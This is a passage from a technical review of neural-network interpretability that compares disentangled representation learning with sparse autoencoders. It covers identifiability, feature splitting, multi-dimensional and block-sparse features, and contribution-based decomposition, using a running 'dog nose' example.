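In the kitchen scenes, "contains onions" implies "contains vegetables" because an onion is a kind of vegetable, so these scenes also test kinds. The closest case to "dog nose" comes from MonoQPM, which split a bird feature into one concept for white water birds and one for birds that resemble flycatchers. Norrenbrock and colleagues could not tell from the pictures whether the feature responded to the eye of every bird or to something specific to each group. If it responded to eyes, the method had divided "eye" into the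 eyes of two kinds of bird. But the method can only make divisions that follow the classes. It could separate a dog's nose from a fox's, but if a feature responded to both the nose and the paws of every dog, the class labels would not distinguish the two.

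## How does this relate to disentangled representation learning?

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for separate signals in an already trained network. In disentangled representation learning, they instead try to train a network that keeps the signals apart from the start. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013) described the aim as separating the factors of variation in the data, which are the distinct facts that together determine an input. For pictures of a toy dog on a table, these could be the toy's position, its colour and the direction of the light. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual interpretation of this aim, that a change in one factor should change only one factor in the representation.

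### Factors as independent changes

This leaves open what counts as a factor, and whether each factor has to fit into a single variable. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, answer both questions by looking at how the world can change. In their example, an object moves around on a grid and changes colour. If it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the other, and its colour moves around a circle of hues. With $N$ columns, $N$ rows and $N$ hues, one representation stores three points on circles, one each for the column, the row and the hue. For column, row or hue number $k$, the point is

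$$\left(\cos \frac{360^\circ k}{N},\; \sin \frac{360^\circ k}{N}\right) .$$

Moving the object one column to the right turns the first point by $1/N$ of a full turn and leaves the other two where they are.

In general, the possible changes form a group $G$, which we assume splits into a product of subgroups $G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, here one each for columns, rows and hues. A representation $f$ is disentangled with respect to this split if $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$ for every change $g$ and every state $w$ of the world, and if each subgroup acts on its own subspace of the representation and leaves the other subspaces unchanged.

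A subspace can have several dimensions, so a factor doesn't need its own neuron or even its own direction. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small could count as one factor in two dimensions. Under this definition, no representation can keep rotations around three axes in three separate subspaces, because turning an object by 90 degrees around one axis and then another gives a different result from doing it in the opposite order. Whether a representation is disentangled also depends on how the factors are chosen. A representation with one subspace for position and one for colour is disentangled if position is a single factor, but entangled if columns and rows are separate factors.

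*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* applies the definition to recognising objects, where an object's identity, such as "dog", stays the same when its position and size change.

In this 2022 paper's terms, "dog" is what stays the same while the factors change. Most of the finer signals in the earlier sections, such as "dark and on a dog's nose", are about identity, which the symmetry-based definition holds fixed.

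### The β-VAE

Most methods for learning disentangled representations without labels build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its code is short (ten latents in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues) and noisy. For each picture $x$, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every latent, and then draws the latent's value at random from the normal distribution they define. The decoder turns the drawn values $z$ into a probability $p(x \mid z)$ for the picture. Higgins and other co-authors introduced the β-VAE in 2017. Its training maximises the average over all pictures of

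$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\right) .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the latents' distribution for this picture, $q(z \mid x)$, lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, in which all latents are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One latent contributes

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right) .$$

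A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture incurs no penalty and carries no information. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is far more precise, and incurs a penalty of about 2.3 in an ordinary VAE, where $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 4, the penalty rises to 9.2, so the network will store the toy's position this precisely only if doing so raises $\log p(x \mid z)$ by more than that. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits how much information the code can carry. It also discourages latents that depend on each other, because the prior treats them as independent. The related methods FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise this dependence directly.

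### Two codes for the same pictures

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the toy's position $p$ and colour $c$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{p - c}{\sqrt 2} .$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same distribution as $p$ and $c$. A decoder can compute $p$ and $c$ from $u$ and $v$ and draw exactly the same pictures, so both codes fit the data equally well. But changing only the colour changes both $u$ and $v$. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which code is disentangled.

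The theorem covers all independent factors with a continuous distribution. The proof converts each factor to a normally distributed variable, applies a rotation or reflection that mixes them all, and converts the results back. For example, if position and colour are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a position of 0.5 and a colour of 0.9 become 0.82 and 0.18 in the mixed code. If only the colour then changes, to 0.5, both entries become 0.5.

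A method can still succeed if its built-in biases suit the data. To test whether existing methods succeed, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple pictures. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Computing these scores requires the true factors, so a researcher without labels couldn't pick out the good runs. Settings that scored best on one data set did at least as well as a random model on another in only 59% of trials.

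For most methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn latent values less dependent on each other, as intended. But the means, which researchers normally use as the representation, became more dependent.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that learning has to rely on labels, implicit supervision or assumptions that fit the data. Video is one source of extra information. If the toy slides across the table, $p$ changes from frame to frame and $c$ stays constant, while $u$ and $v$ both change. A method that prefers codes in which few entries change at a time will choose $p$ and $c$. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could find useful factors by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim,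 in its title, that such interaction is required.

### "Dog" and "dog nose" are not independent

Disentangling and splitting a coarse signal both aim to represent separate facts with separate variables, but they usually assume different kinds of facts. The image datasets used in disentanglement studies have few factors. For example, dSprites, a dataset of shapes, has five. Every image has a value for each factor, and the values are independent. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has thousands of latents, most of which are inactive on any given input, and many depend on each other.

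Suppose that half of all pictures show a dog, that the nose is visible in 80% of these, and that no other picture shows a nose. Both "dog" and "nose" are then present in 40% of pictures, and their correlation is

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.82 .$$

The uncertainty about the nose is 0.97 bits when we don't know whether there is a dog, and 0.36 bits on average when we do. The two signals therefore share 0.61 bits of information.

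A penalty on dependence therefore discourages storing both "dog" and "nose". In a VAE with two on-off latents, whose prior gives each the right frequency but treats them as independent, storing "dog" takes 1 bit per picture and storing "nose" takes 0.97, for a total of 1.97 bits. The two facts together contain only 1.36 bits, because they share 0.61 bits. $\beta$ multiplies these extra 0.61 bits along with the rest.

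The code needs no extra bits if the second latent means "nose visible, given a dog". In pictures without a dog, this latent follows its prior and adds no bits. In pictures with a dog it adds 0.72 bits, which is 0.36 bits on average over all pictures, so the total falls to 1.36 bits. The two latents are then independent, and a later layer can compute "nose" as their conjunction. However, this code cannot represent a nose without a dog, such as the rubber nose on a child's costume.

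The symmetry-based definition has trouble with the original pair too. Hiding or showing the nose has no effect when there is no dog, so the order of changes matters. If we add a dog with a hidden nose and then turn its head, the nose becomes visible. If we make the same changes in the reverse order, the nose is still hidden. The three possible situations (no dog, a dog with a hidden nose, and a dog with a visible nose) don't form a grid of two factors, as positions and colours do.

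In hierarchical disentanglement, this kind of recoding is part of the aim. In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021), Ross and Doshi-Velez consider data in which some factors exist only for certain values of others. For example, the direction a dog's nose points has a value only in pictures that contain a dog. The SAEs with built-in parent and child features follow the same pattern.

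Many correlations are looser than this, and no simple recoding removes them. For example, dogs with dark fur may usually have dark noses, though some don't. Träuble and colleagues studied such cases in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2021) and found that the learned latents reflected the correlations between the factors. Weak supervision during training or a small number of labels afterwards could correct this.

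### Is there only one sparse dictionary?

SAEs also learn without labels, but the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem allows decoders of any complexity and assumes factors with continuous distributions, whereas an SAE has a linear decoder and most of its latents are exactly zero.

Rarity alone can remove some of the ambiguity. If two independent on-off features are each present in half of all inputs, the signals "first feature" and "exactly one of the two" are also independent, so independence doesn't single out the original pair. If each feature is present in only 10% of inputs, "exactly one of the two" is true for 18% of all inputs but for 90% of those with the first feature. This alternative pair is then dependent, so a search for independent signals would reject it.

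In practice, however, SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this to the ambiguity in disentangled representation learning. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from their order and sign. The activations must match as well as the directions because the same dictionary can often rebuild a vector from different sets of latents.

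Nelson and colleagues prove that SAEs with a low reconstruction error are nearly identifiable under certain conditions. For any two inputs, all the directions used by one or both must be nearly orthogonal to each other, and the sets of active latents must be varied enough. In particular, for every latent, some pairs of inputs must have only that latent in common. A "dog nose" latent that is never active without "dog" breaks this condition, because two inputs that share it also share "dog". The latent "nose visible, given a dog" breaks it for the same reason. Two alternatives, "dog with a visible nose" and "dog with a hidden nose", could satisfy it, but then no single latent means "dog".

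They also tested three changes to the standard SAE, adding them one after another. The table gives the overlap between separate training runs, meaning the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| SAE | Artificial data | Language model (Pythia-160M) | Vision model (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
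| Also with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also with an encoder that works in several steps | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Each SAE uses 40 latents per input, so an overlap of 0.52 means two runs share about 27 of them. Together, the three changes solve the problem for artificial data, where the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. On real networks, the last change improves the reconstruction but makes the runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining difficulty comes from the optimisation. Real activations may also fit the assumptions less well than artificial ones.

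*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features from one large dictionary. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must use at least $2K$ entries for some of them. The paper gives the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort when both are present, but describing a tree by itself then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "no sidewalk".

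They also prove that an SAE too small for all the features still recovers the most common ones, provided that either of any two features sometimes occurs without the other. "Dog nose" and "dog" don't meet this condition, but a further theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where the parent is always present with exactly one child. "Dog", "nose visible" and "nose hidden" could form such a family. A large enough SAE then has latents that are active on the right inputs for all three, but their directions are not unique. With strengths $z_d$ and $z_n$ for "dog" and "nose visible" and directions $d$ and $n$,

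$$z_d\, d + z_n\, n = (z_d + \lambda z_n)\, d + z_n\,(n - \lambda d) \qquad \text{for any } \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Both latents are active on the same pictures whatever the value of $\lambda$. A negative $\lambda$ would weaken the "dog" latent whenever the nose is visible, which is feature absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent, because a negative $\lambda$ would then sometimes make the "dog" latent negative. Absorption remains possible if the evidence for the nose is never stronger than the evidence for the dog, as with the elephants and animals in the earlier example.

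To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation. This is good evidence that the directions SAEs find are more stable than many researchers had thought, but weaker evidence that the shared directions are the network's own features, since a bias common to all SAEs could also make them agree.

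Their results also suggest a different explanation of feature splitting. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent missed most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", which had latents of their own. The largest SAEs again had a general latent for words starting with "a". This dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest one, so the tight limit on active latents may cause the splitting more than the dictionary size does. This fits the finding by Chanin and colleagues that sparser SAEs show more absorption, but gives more reason for optimism about large dictionaries.

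### New combinations of known factors

Researchers hope that disentangled representations will let a network handle combinations of properties it has never seen. If it has learned about red triangles and blue squares, it should handle blue triangles too. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models that had separated the properties very well. During training, each model received two pictures and had to draw the first with one property, such as the shape, taken from the second. This gave it far more information about the properties than unlabelled pictures would.

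The training pictures included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never a square on the right. When the models had to reproduce a square on the right, they typically drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct position. In other datasets, they failed in the same way with blue pill shapes and with cylinders in part of the vertical range.

The encoders also contributed to the failure by placing the new pictures in the wrong part of the code, close to combinations from training. Montero and colleagues then removed the decoder and trained encoders directly on the true values of the factors, but these encoders still failed on the new combinations. In another test, they kept a decoder that had learned from all combinations and retrained only the encoder, which failed again.

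The models did succeed when the two factors affected different pixels. For example, they could combine a new pair of floor and wall colours because they could read each colour from its own part of the picture. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they interact. A dog's nose and the direction of its head also interact this way, so representing them separately isn't enough for a network to work out how the nose looks from a new angle.

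Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined the decoder alone. They trained it to draw a blurred dot from perfectly separated coordinates $x$ and $y$, using no training pictures with a dot in the middle. When they asked for a dot in the middle, the network drew several dots. It had combined training pictures with the right $x$ or the right $y$, and its later layers had mixed the two coordinates together again.

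The blurred dot at pixel $(i, j)$ has the brightness

$$e^{-\left((i-x)^2 + (j-y)^2\right)/2s^2} = e^{-(i-x)^2/2s^2} \cdot e^{-(j-y)^2/2s^2} ,$$

which is the product of a vertical stripe at $x$ and a horizontal stripe at $y$. Liang and colleagues therefore added pictures of single stripes to the training data. The network learned to draw each coordinate as a stripe in its early layers, and later layers kept only the place where the stripes crossed, which is a conjunction. It could then draw dots in regions that the training data had left out. Doubling the width of the picture doubled the amount of training data the network needed, compared with an eightfold increase when it learned from dots alone. A special architecture that gave each coordinate its own two-dimensional map, with a penalty that kept the maps simple, also worked.

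The task is very simple, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that the remedy works everywhere. But this experiment and the encoder results together show that a network can have separate variables for two facts in one layer and still fail to combine them correctly in the next.

### Does separation help with reasoning?

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested another supposed benefit. They used puzzles from a common type of intelligence test, in which eight pictures follow a logical rule and the solver chooses the ninth from six candidates. They trained 720 networks to represent the pictures. Half were VAEs designed for disentangling, and half were trained with BYOL, a method that doesn't aim to disentangle. For each representation, they then trained ten networks to solve the puzzles.

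The best BYOL representations did slightly better than the best VAEs on one set of puzzles and clearly better on the other, with up to 78% correct answers against 69%, but they scored much lower on disentanglement. Success depended more on informativeness, which Nai and colleagues measured by how accurately linear readouts predicted the factors. Among the VAEs, the rank correlation between this accuracy and success with one type of puzzle solver was 0.86 at the end of training, compared with 0 to 0.57 for the measures of disentanglement. Among VAEs with similar informativeness, the more disentangled ones did slightly better early in training, but this advantage faded.

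The disentanglement scores in this study measure whether each factor has its own entry in the code. A representation can score poorly and still hold the factors in separate directions, from which a linear readout can easily recover them. The results are therefore evidence against the need for one neuron per fact, but not against separate directions, which linear readouts and SAEs rely on.

### Learning factors from many tasks

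A network may also separate factors because its tasks require them. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a network that receives a series of noisy measurements of a hidden point with $D$ coordinates, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. The network has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about whether the point lies on one side of a given line (or, in more dimensions, a plane).

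They prove that a network that answers with the correct probabilities must contain an estimate of the hidden point, provided that there is noise and the questions include $D$ lines or planes in independent directions. With common output functions, a linear readout can approximately recover this estimate. The probabilities determine the estimate because each probability of "yes" depends on the estimate's distance from the line. For example, if the remaining uncertainty about the point has a standard deviation of 0.1, a probability of 84% means the estimate is 0.1 beyond the line, and 50% means it is on the line. Two such distances from lines that cross are enough to locate a point in a plane. Without noise, every answer would be a certain yes or no, which would give only the side of the line that the point is on.

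In experiments with two coordinates, Vafidis and colleagues trained a linear readout on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variance there, almost as much as a readout trained on the whole plane. The angle between the directions for the two coordinates approached 90 degrees as the number of questions grew, and in transformers it was close to 90 degrees with only a few questions. Individual neurons still responded to both coordinates, so a measure based on one factor per neuron would have missed the separation.

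These results don't fully solve the problem of the two codes. The network's state contains the hidden point, but $(p + c)/\sqrt 2$ can be read out just as well as $p$, so labels or particular tasks are still needed to determine which axes matter. Vafidis and colleagues also assume that the hidden facts form independent coordinates, but "dog" and "dog nose" are not independent.

The number of tasks may nevertheless help explain when a network separates the two. If every dog in the training pictures has a visible nose and "dog" is the only label, as in the earlier example, that label doesn't provide enough information to separate the nose from the dog. Adding a second label, such as which way the dog is facing, would encourage the network to represent the nose separately, as long as the pictures include dogs facing in different directions.

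## Which finer signals does a network use?

Suppose each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, and a layer represents it as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can reconstruct every activation vector exactly, but nine latents, one for each coloured shape, can too. Smith (2024) uses this example in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* to warn that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large dictionary could learn the nine combinations when the network has six features.

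Both dictionaries fit the activation vectors, so the next layer's weights are better evidence of which one is right. A unit that responds to anything red needs one connection if we describe it with the six latents and three if we use the nine. A unit that responds only to red triangles needs two connections and a bias with the six latents, but only one connection with the nine. A network can contain both kinds of unit.

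### Taking latents apart

Researchers can test whether latents are basic units by trying to decompose them further. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary directions instead of on activation vectors. One experiment started with a dictionary of 49,152 latents that Bussmann and Leask had used for GPT-2 small, and approximated each latent's direction as a sum of about four meta-latents from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and energy, and words that start with a capital E.

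They also tested whether editing these parts changes the language model's predictions. Replacing the whole "Tokyo" latent with the "Paris" latent changed the country, continent, language and currency that the model predicted for Tokyo. Swapping only some of the meta-latents changed the predicted language to French and the currency to the euro, but left the country and continent the same. However, they found such edits by trying every combination of Tokyo's four and Paris's five meta-latents, well over a hundred in all, so some may have worked by luck. A meta-latent for words ending in "-us" could also change Tokyo's predicted country to France, which is hard to explain.

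It isn't clear where this process should stop. The sums only approximate the original directions, and the part of "Einstein" they leave out may be what is unique to Einstein. A smaller SAE trained directly on the activations gave a similar list of parts. One commenter added that even ideal latents might be described by a smaller, slightly inaccurate dictionary, as long as leaving out rare properties added little error. So the experiment is good evidence that SAE latents can be divided, but weak evidence that the network itself uses meta-latents.

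*Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* starts from inputs instead of directions. It uses a random sample of latents from layer 20 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. ChatGPT proposed five components of each latent's description and wrote three sentences about each component. About 35% of the latents were active across all five components. Others were narrower than their descriptions. For example, one latent described as Denmark's historical and political context was active mostly on sentences about war, especially the German occupation. About a third of the latents were never active on the test sentences, partly because ChatGPT sometimes described a character, such as a curly brace, without including it in the sentence.

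The 35% is hard to interpret because the test doesn't distinguish a latent that sums several components from one that covers several alternatives. Suppose the "Einstein" direction is the sum of five equally strong directions at right angles, scaled to length 1. A text with all five components then gives a reading of 2.24, but a text with only one gives 0.45, which the encoder's bias could easily remove. The latent would fail the test even though it decomposes perfectly. A latent that passes is active on each component alone, so it looks more like a coarse signal that covers five alternatives.

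### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The coloured shapes suggest that a network's features are either the six or the nine. An interpretability researcher proposed an example in an online discussion where this choice is impossible. A language model has directions for a thousand animals, all within a space of only fifty dimensions. That space also has fifty directions with their own meaning, such as size, furriness and length of tail. Each animal is a particular combination of these attributes, so we can write the same activation vector in two ways:

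$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j .$$

Some later circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up a fact about elephants. Others read the attribute directions. For example, a circuit that links furry animals to allergies reads "furry" regardless of species, and a circuit about economic growth might read the same "size" direction as one about elephants. Each circuit uses an ordinary linear readout, so the network uses both sets of signals in its computation.

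But the two sets can't simply be combined into one dictionary. If "size" is (1, 0), "furriness" is (0, 1) and "elephant" is (0.8, −0.6), then the vector for an elephant can be written as 1 times "elephant", or as 0.8 times "size" minus 0.6 times "furriness". Adding all three directions at these strengths gives (1.6, −1.2), twice the real vector. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then the dictionary gives "elephant" a strength of 0.5, while the circuit reads 1.

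Using only animal latents or only attributes to diagram the network doesn't help either, because some circuits then need many connections. The circuit that reads "size" has up to a thousand connections with animal latents, and the circuit that reads "elephant" has fifty with attributes.

Another researcher replied that the attributes are the only basic units here and that the animals are just common combinations of them, like "red triangle". A model with a true "elephant" feature could combine it with any attributes, so it could distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. This model can't, because it has no label for "elephant" apart from the attributes.

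The proposer agreed that the model has no such label but argued that this doesn't matter. Reading along the "elephant" direction still works because two animals' directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 ($1/\sqrt{50}$). The model can also add a few extra attributes to an animal, though adding "cute" to "rabbit" gives a slightly higher value for "cute" than usual because rabbits are already cute. Calling the attributes basic doesn't make the elephant circuit easier to understand, and we could equally call the neurons basic, since every feature is a combination of them.

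A third participant imagined further training that adds a new attribute, such as an animal's value in Scrabble. Old circuits would keep reading the old combination of attributes, while new circuits would read one that includes the Scrabble value, so the two would no longer share an "elephant" signal. The proposer answered that any network could shift its directions during further training, and that a good method should report two similar but distinct signals.

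The critics have a point if the network must handle arbitrary combinations, as it would for colours and shapes. The proposer's case seems stronger for species, whose attributes nearly always occur together. The example is hypothetical, but something similar could happen with dogs. One circuit might read "poodle" while another reads "curly fur", which is part of the poodle direction. The proposer suggested first decomposing the network's weights into simple circuits, then finding the directions each one reads and writes.

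### When a signal needs two dimensions

Both dictionaries in this example consist of single directions. Engels and colleagues argue that some features need several dimensions, because they are neither mixtures nor separable into independent parts. To test for independent parts in a plane, they rotate its two axes to every angle and find the smallest amount of information the two coordinates share. For the weekday circle in GPT-2 small, this minimum was 0.95 bits, so no rotation made the coordinates close to independent. They also ranked 1,000 clusters of latents by this measure and a test for mixtures, and the clusters for weekdays, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

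The evidence that language models arrange the weekdays in a circle comes from statistics about their activation vectors, and a network might not use that circle. Engels and colleagues therefore asked language models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, about as many as it would get by guessing, even though it also arranges the weekdays in a circle.

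In Mistral and Llama, they then moved the point for the day in the question to another day's place on the circle, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about the other day. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the two coordinates act together as one signal for the day.

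Engels and colleagues found the circle for this test by fitting a plane to the days of the week. In layer 8 of Mistral, a plane from a cluster of SAE latents worked nearly as well. After the change, the model's score for the new answer exceeded its score for the old one by an average of 2.01 with this plane and 2.58 with the fitted one. So SAE latents can lead researchers to a signal that the network uses even if no single latent is that signal. Engels and colleagues found few other such signals that they could interpret, and don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

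### Blocks instead of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the extra dimensions into the dictionary. Their block-sparse featurizers replace each latent with a block of several directions. With $D_g$ for the directions in block $g$ and $z_g$ for a short list of coordinates, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g ,$$

where $S$ contains the few blocks that are active. In one version, these are the $k$ blocks with the longest lists $z_g$. An ordinary SAE limits the number of active latents, while this method limits the number of active blocks and lets the coordinates inside each one vary freely, including below zero.

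A block's length therefore indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its position indicates which variant. In the vision transformer DINOv3, one block is active on a rabbit's face, with the nose and the eyes in different regions of the block. Suppose nose patches have the coordinates (2, 0) and eye patches (0, 2). Both have length 2, which is the coarse signal "rabbit's face", and a readout along (1, 0) gives the finer signal "nose". Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* includes examples of a block that moves smoothly from the bottom of an arch to its top, and of blocks that follow the parts of a wolf's body through a video. These descriptions are based on coloured overlays on pictures, without part labels to check them.

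The researchers tested the blocks on artificial vectors made by adding points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE. This data matches the method's assumptions, so the good result is not surprising. A comparison with another recent method is more informative. That method assumes that each vector comes from only one of several regions, and it recovered 38%. It recovered 88% after the researchers changed it to add the regions' contributions together.

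For real activations, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe a vector to a given accuracy. The description includes a list of the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks make the list much shorter, since choosing 5 blocks out of 1,000 takes 43 bits, while choosing 15 separate latents out of 3,000 takes 133. DINOv3's vectors had the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. This is good evidence that single directions are an inefficient way to describe the layer, but later layers don't necessarily use the description that is shortest for a researcher.

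The method also suggests a different interpretation of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Gorton had found latents for curve orientations that no neuron covered. A single block represents all the orientations as positions on a closed loop. About 59% of the block's variance repeats every 360 degrees, 18% every 180 degrees and 12% every 120 degrees. The 180-degree part explains why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. On this view, the neurons and latents for single orientations each capture part of one continuous signal.

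The image generator Stable Diffusion XL provides more direct evidence of an effect. Moving the activations within one block made the network draw pretzels with different twists and braids, so the picture depends on the position within the block as well as the block's length.

### Does every computation have its own signal?

All these methods assume that the network has a signal, either a direction or a block, for each thing it computes. Smith considers it well supported that many of the features a network uses are directions (the weak version of this assumption), but doubts that all or nearly all of them are (the strong version). Finding many more directions would confirm only the weak version.

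Part of the objection is that it's unclear what counts as one feature. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate feature or a variation of "dog". Some signals may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who collected the inputs on which the counter reads 7 would probably find that they have nothing in common.

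A signal's role can also depend on which circuit uses it. In small language models, Smith found latents that helped match verbs to singular or plural nouns. Their strongest activations across a large collection of text suggested a more specific description. Both descriptions could be right, since a circuit may use only part of what a latent responds to.

Smith's more fundamental argument is that a system can behave as if it knows something without containing a signal for it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched a large tree of continuations, and possibly no single signal inside the program represents the reason for the choice. Similarly, a classifier might use the nose to recognize a dog through many small effects of texture and shape, without ever computing a signal for "dog nose".

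The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. A commenter noted that current methods can't easily distinguish a network that lacks such signals from one whose signals people can't interpret, and Smith agreed that it is hard to design experiments that test the strong version alone. In either case, the network may still respond to noses even if a search for a "dog nose" signal fails.

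In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose letting the level of detail depend on the output being explained, instead of searching for one correct level. They borrow renormalisation from physics, where researchers average out small-scale details and keep the quantities that still affect large-scale measurements. For a network, this would mean choosing an output to explain and an acceptable error, ranking the features by their influence on that output, and discarding those below a cutoff. For example, a "dog nose" feature might be irrelevant to whether a picture contains an animal but essential for working out which way the animal faces.

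The method should also limit how much the discarded features can affect the output. This is easy if the output is a weighted sum. If at most eight discarded features are active at once, none is stronger than 2, and their weights are all within ±0.01, they can change the output by at most 0.16. But later layers are nonlinear and might amplify a small difference. The proposal is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues don't yet have a scheme that gives such guarantees for realistic networks. They also say that networks, unlike physical systems, have no obvious scale along which to average.

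### Measuring contributions

An alternative is to measure effects on the output first and look for patterns afterwards. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, do this with a method called CODEC. It begins with a unit's contribution, which combines how active the unit is with how strongly it affects the output. In the simplest version this is

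$$C_j = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\, h_j ,$$

with $y$ for the output to be explained and $h_j$ for the unit's activation. Suppose the score for "dog" is 3 times "nose" minus 2 times "wheel", and a picture has the activations 1 for "nose", 0.5 for "wheel" and 4 for "grass". The contributions are 3, −1 and 0. "Grass" is the most active unit but contributes nothing.

This simple product can fail when the output levels off. The unit $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ gives 1 for every $x$ above 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the product is 0, even though $x$ produces the entire output. Melander and colleagues therefore mostly use integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one. As $x$ rises from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the contribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In general, the contributions add up to the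 change in the output between the blank input and the real one.

They applied this to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and measured contributions to the score of the category the network ranked first. A channel is one filter applied across the picture. For each picture, they summed each channel's contributions over all positions. At every layer, fewer channels made large contributions than had large activations, and the contributions became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This link weakened in later layers, where channels acted more consistently for or against the network's answer.

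An SAE then decomposed the positive contributions into modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. It had three times as many modes as the layer had channels, and the modes explained 85% of the variance on average. An SAE on the activations explained about as much, 84%. But the contribution modes corresponded more closely to ImageNet categories, especially in the middle layers, even though the SAE received no labels.

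Some of this advantage is built into the method. The contributions for a picture of a panda measure effects on the "panda" score, so they carry information about the network's answer even in a layer that represents pandas poorly. The modes for a category were also stable when the SAE started from a different random seed. This seems better than the results for ordinary SAEs, but the comparison mostly added together all the modes related to a category, so two SAEs could divide "panda" into different finer signals and still agree on the total.

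### Removing and keeping channels

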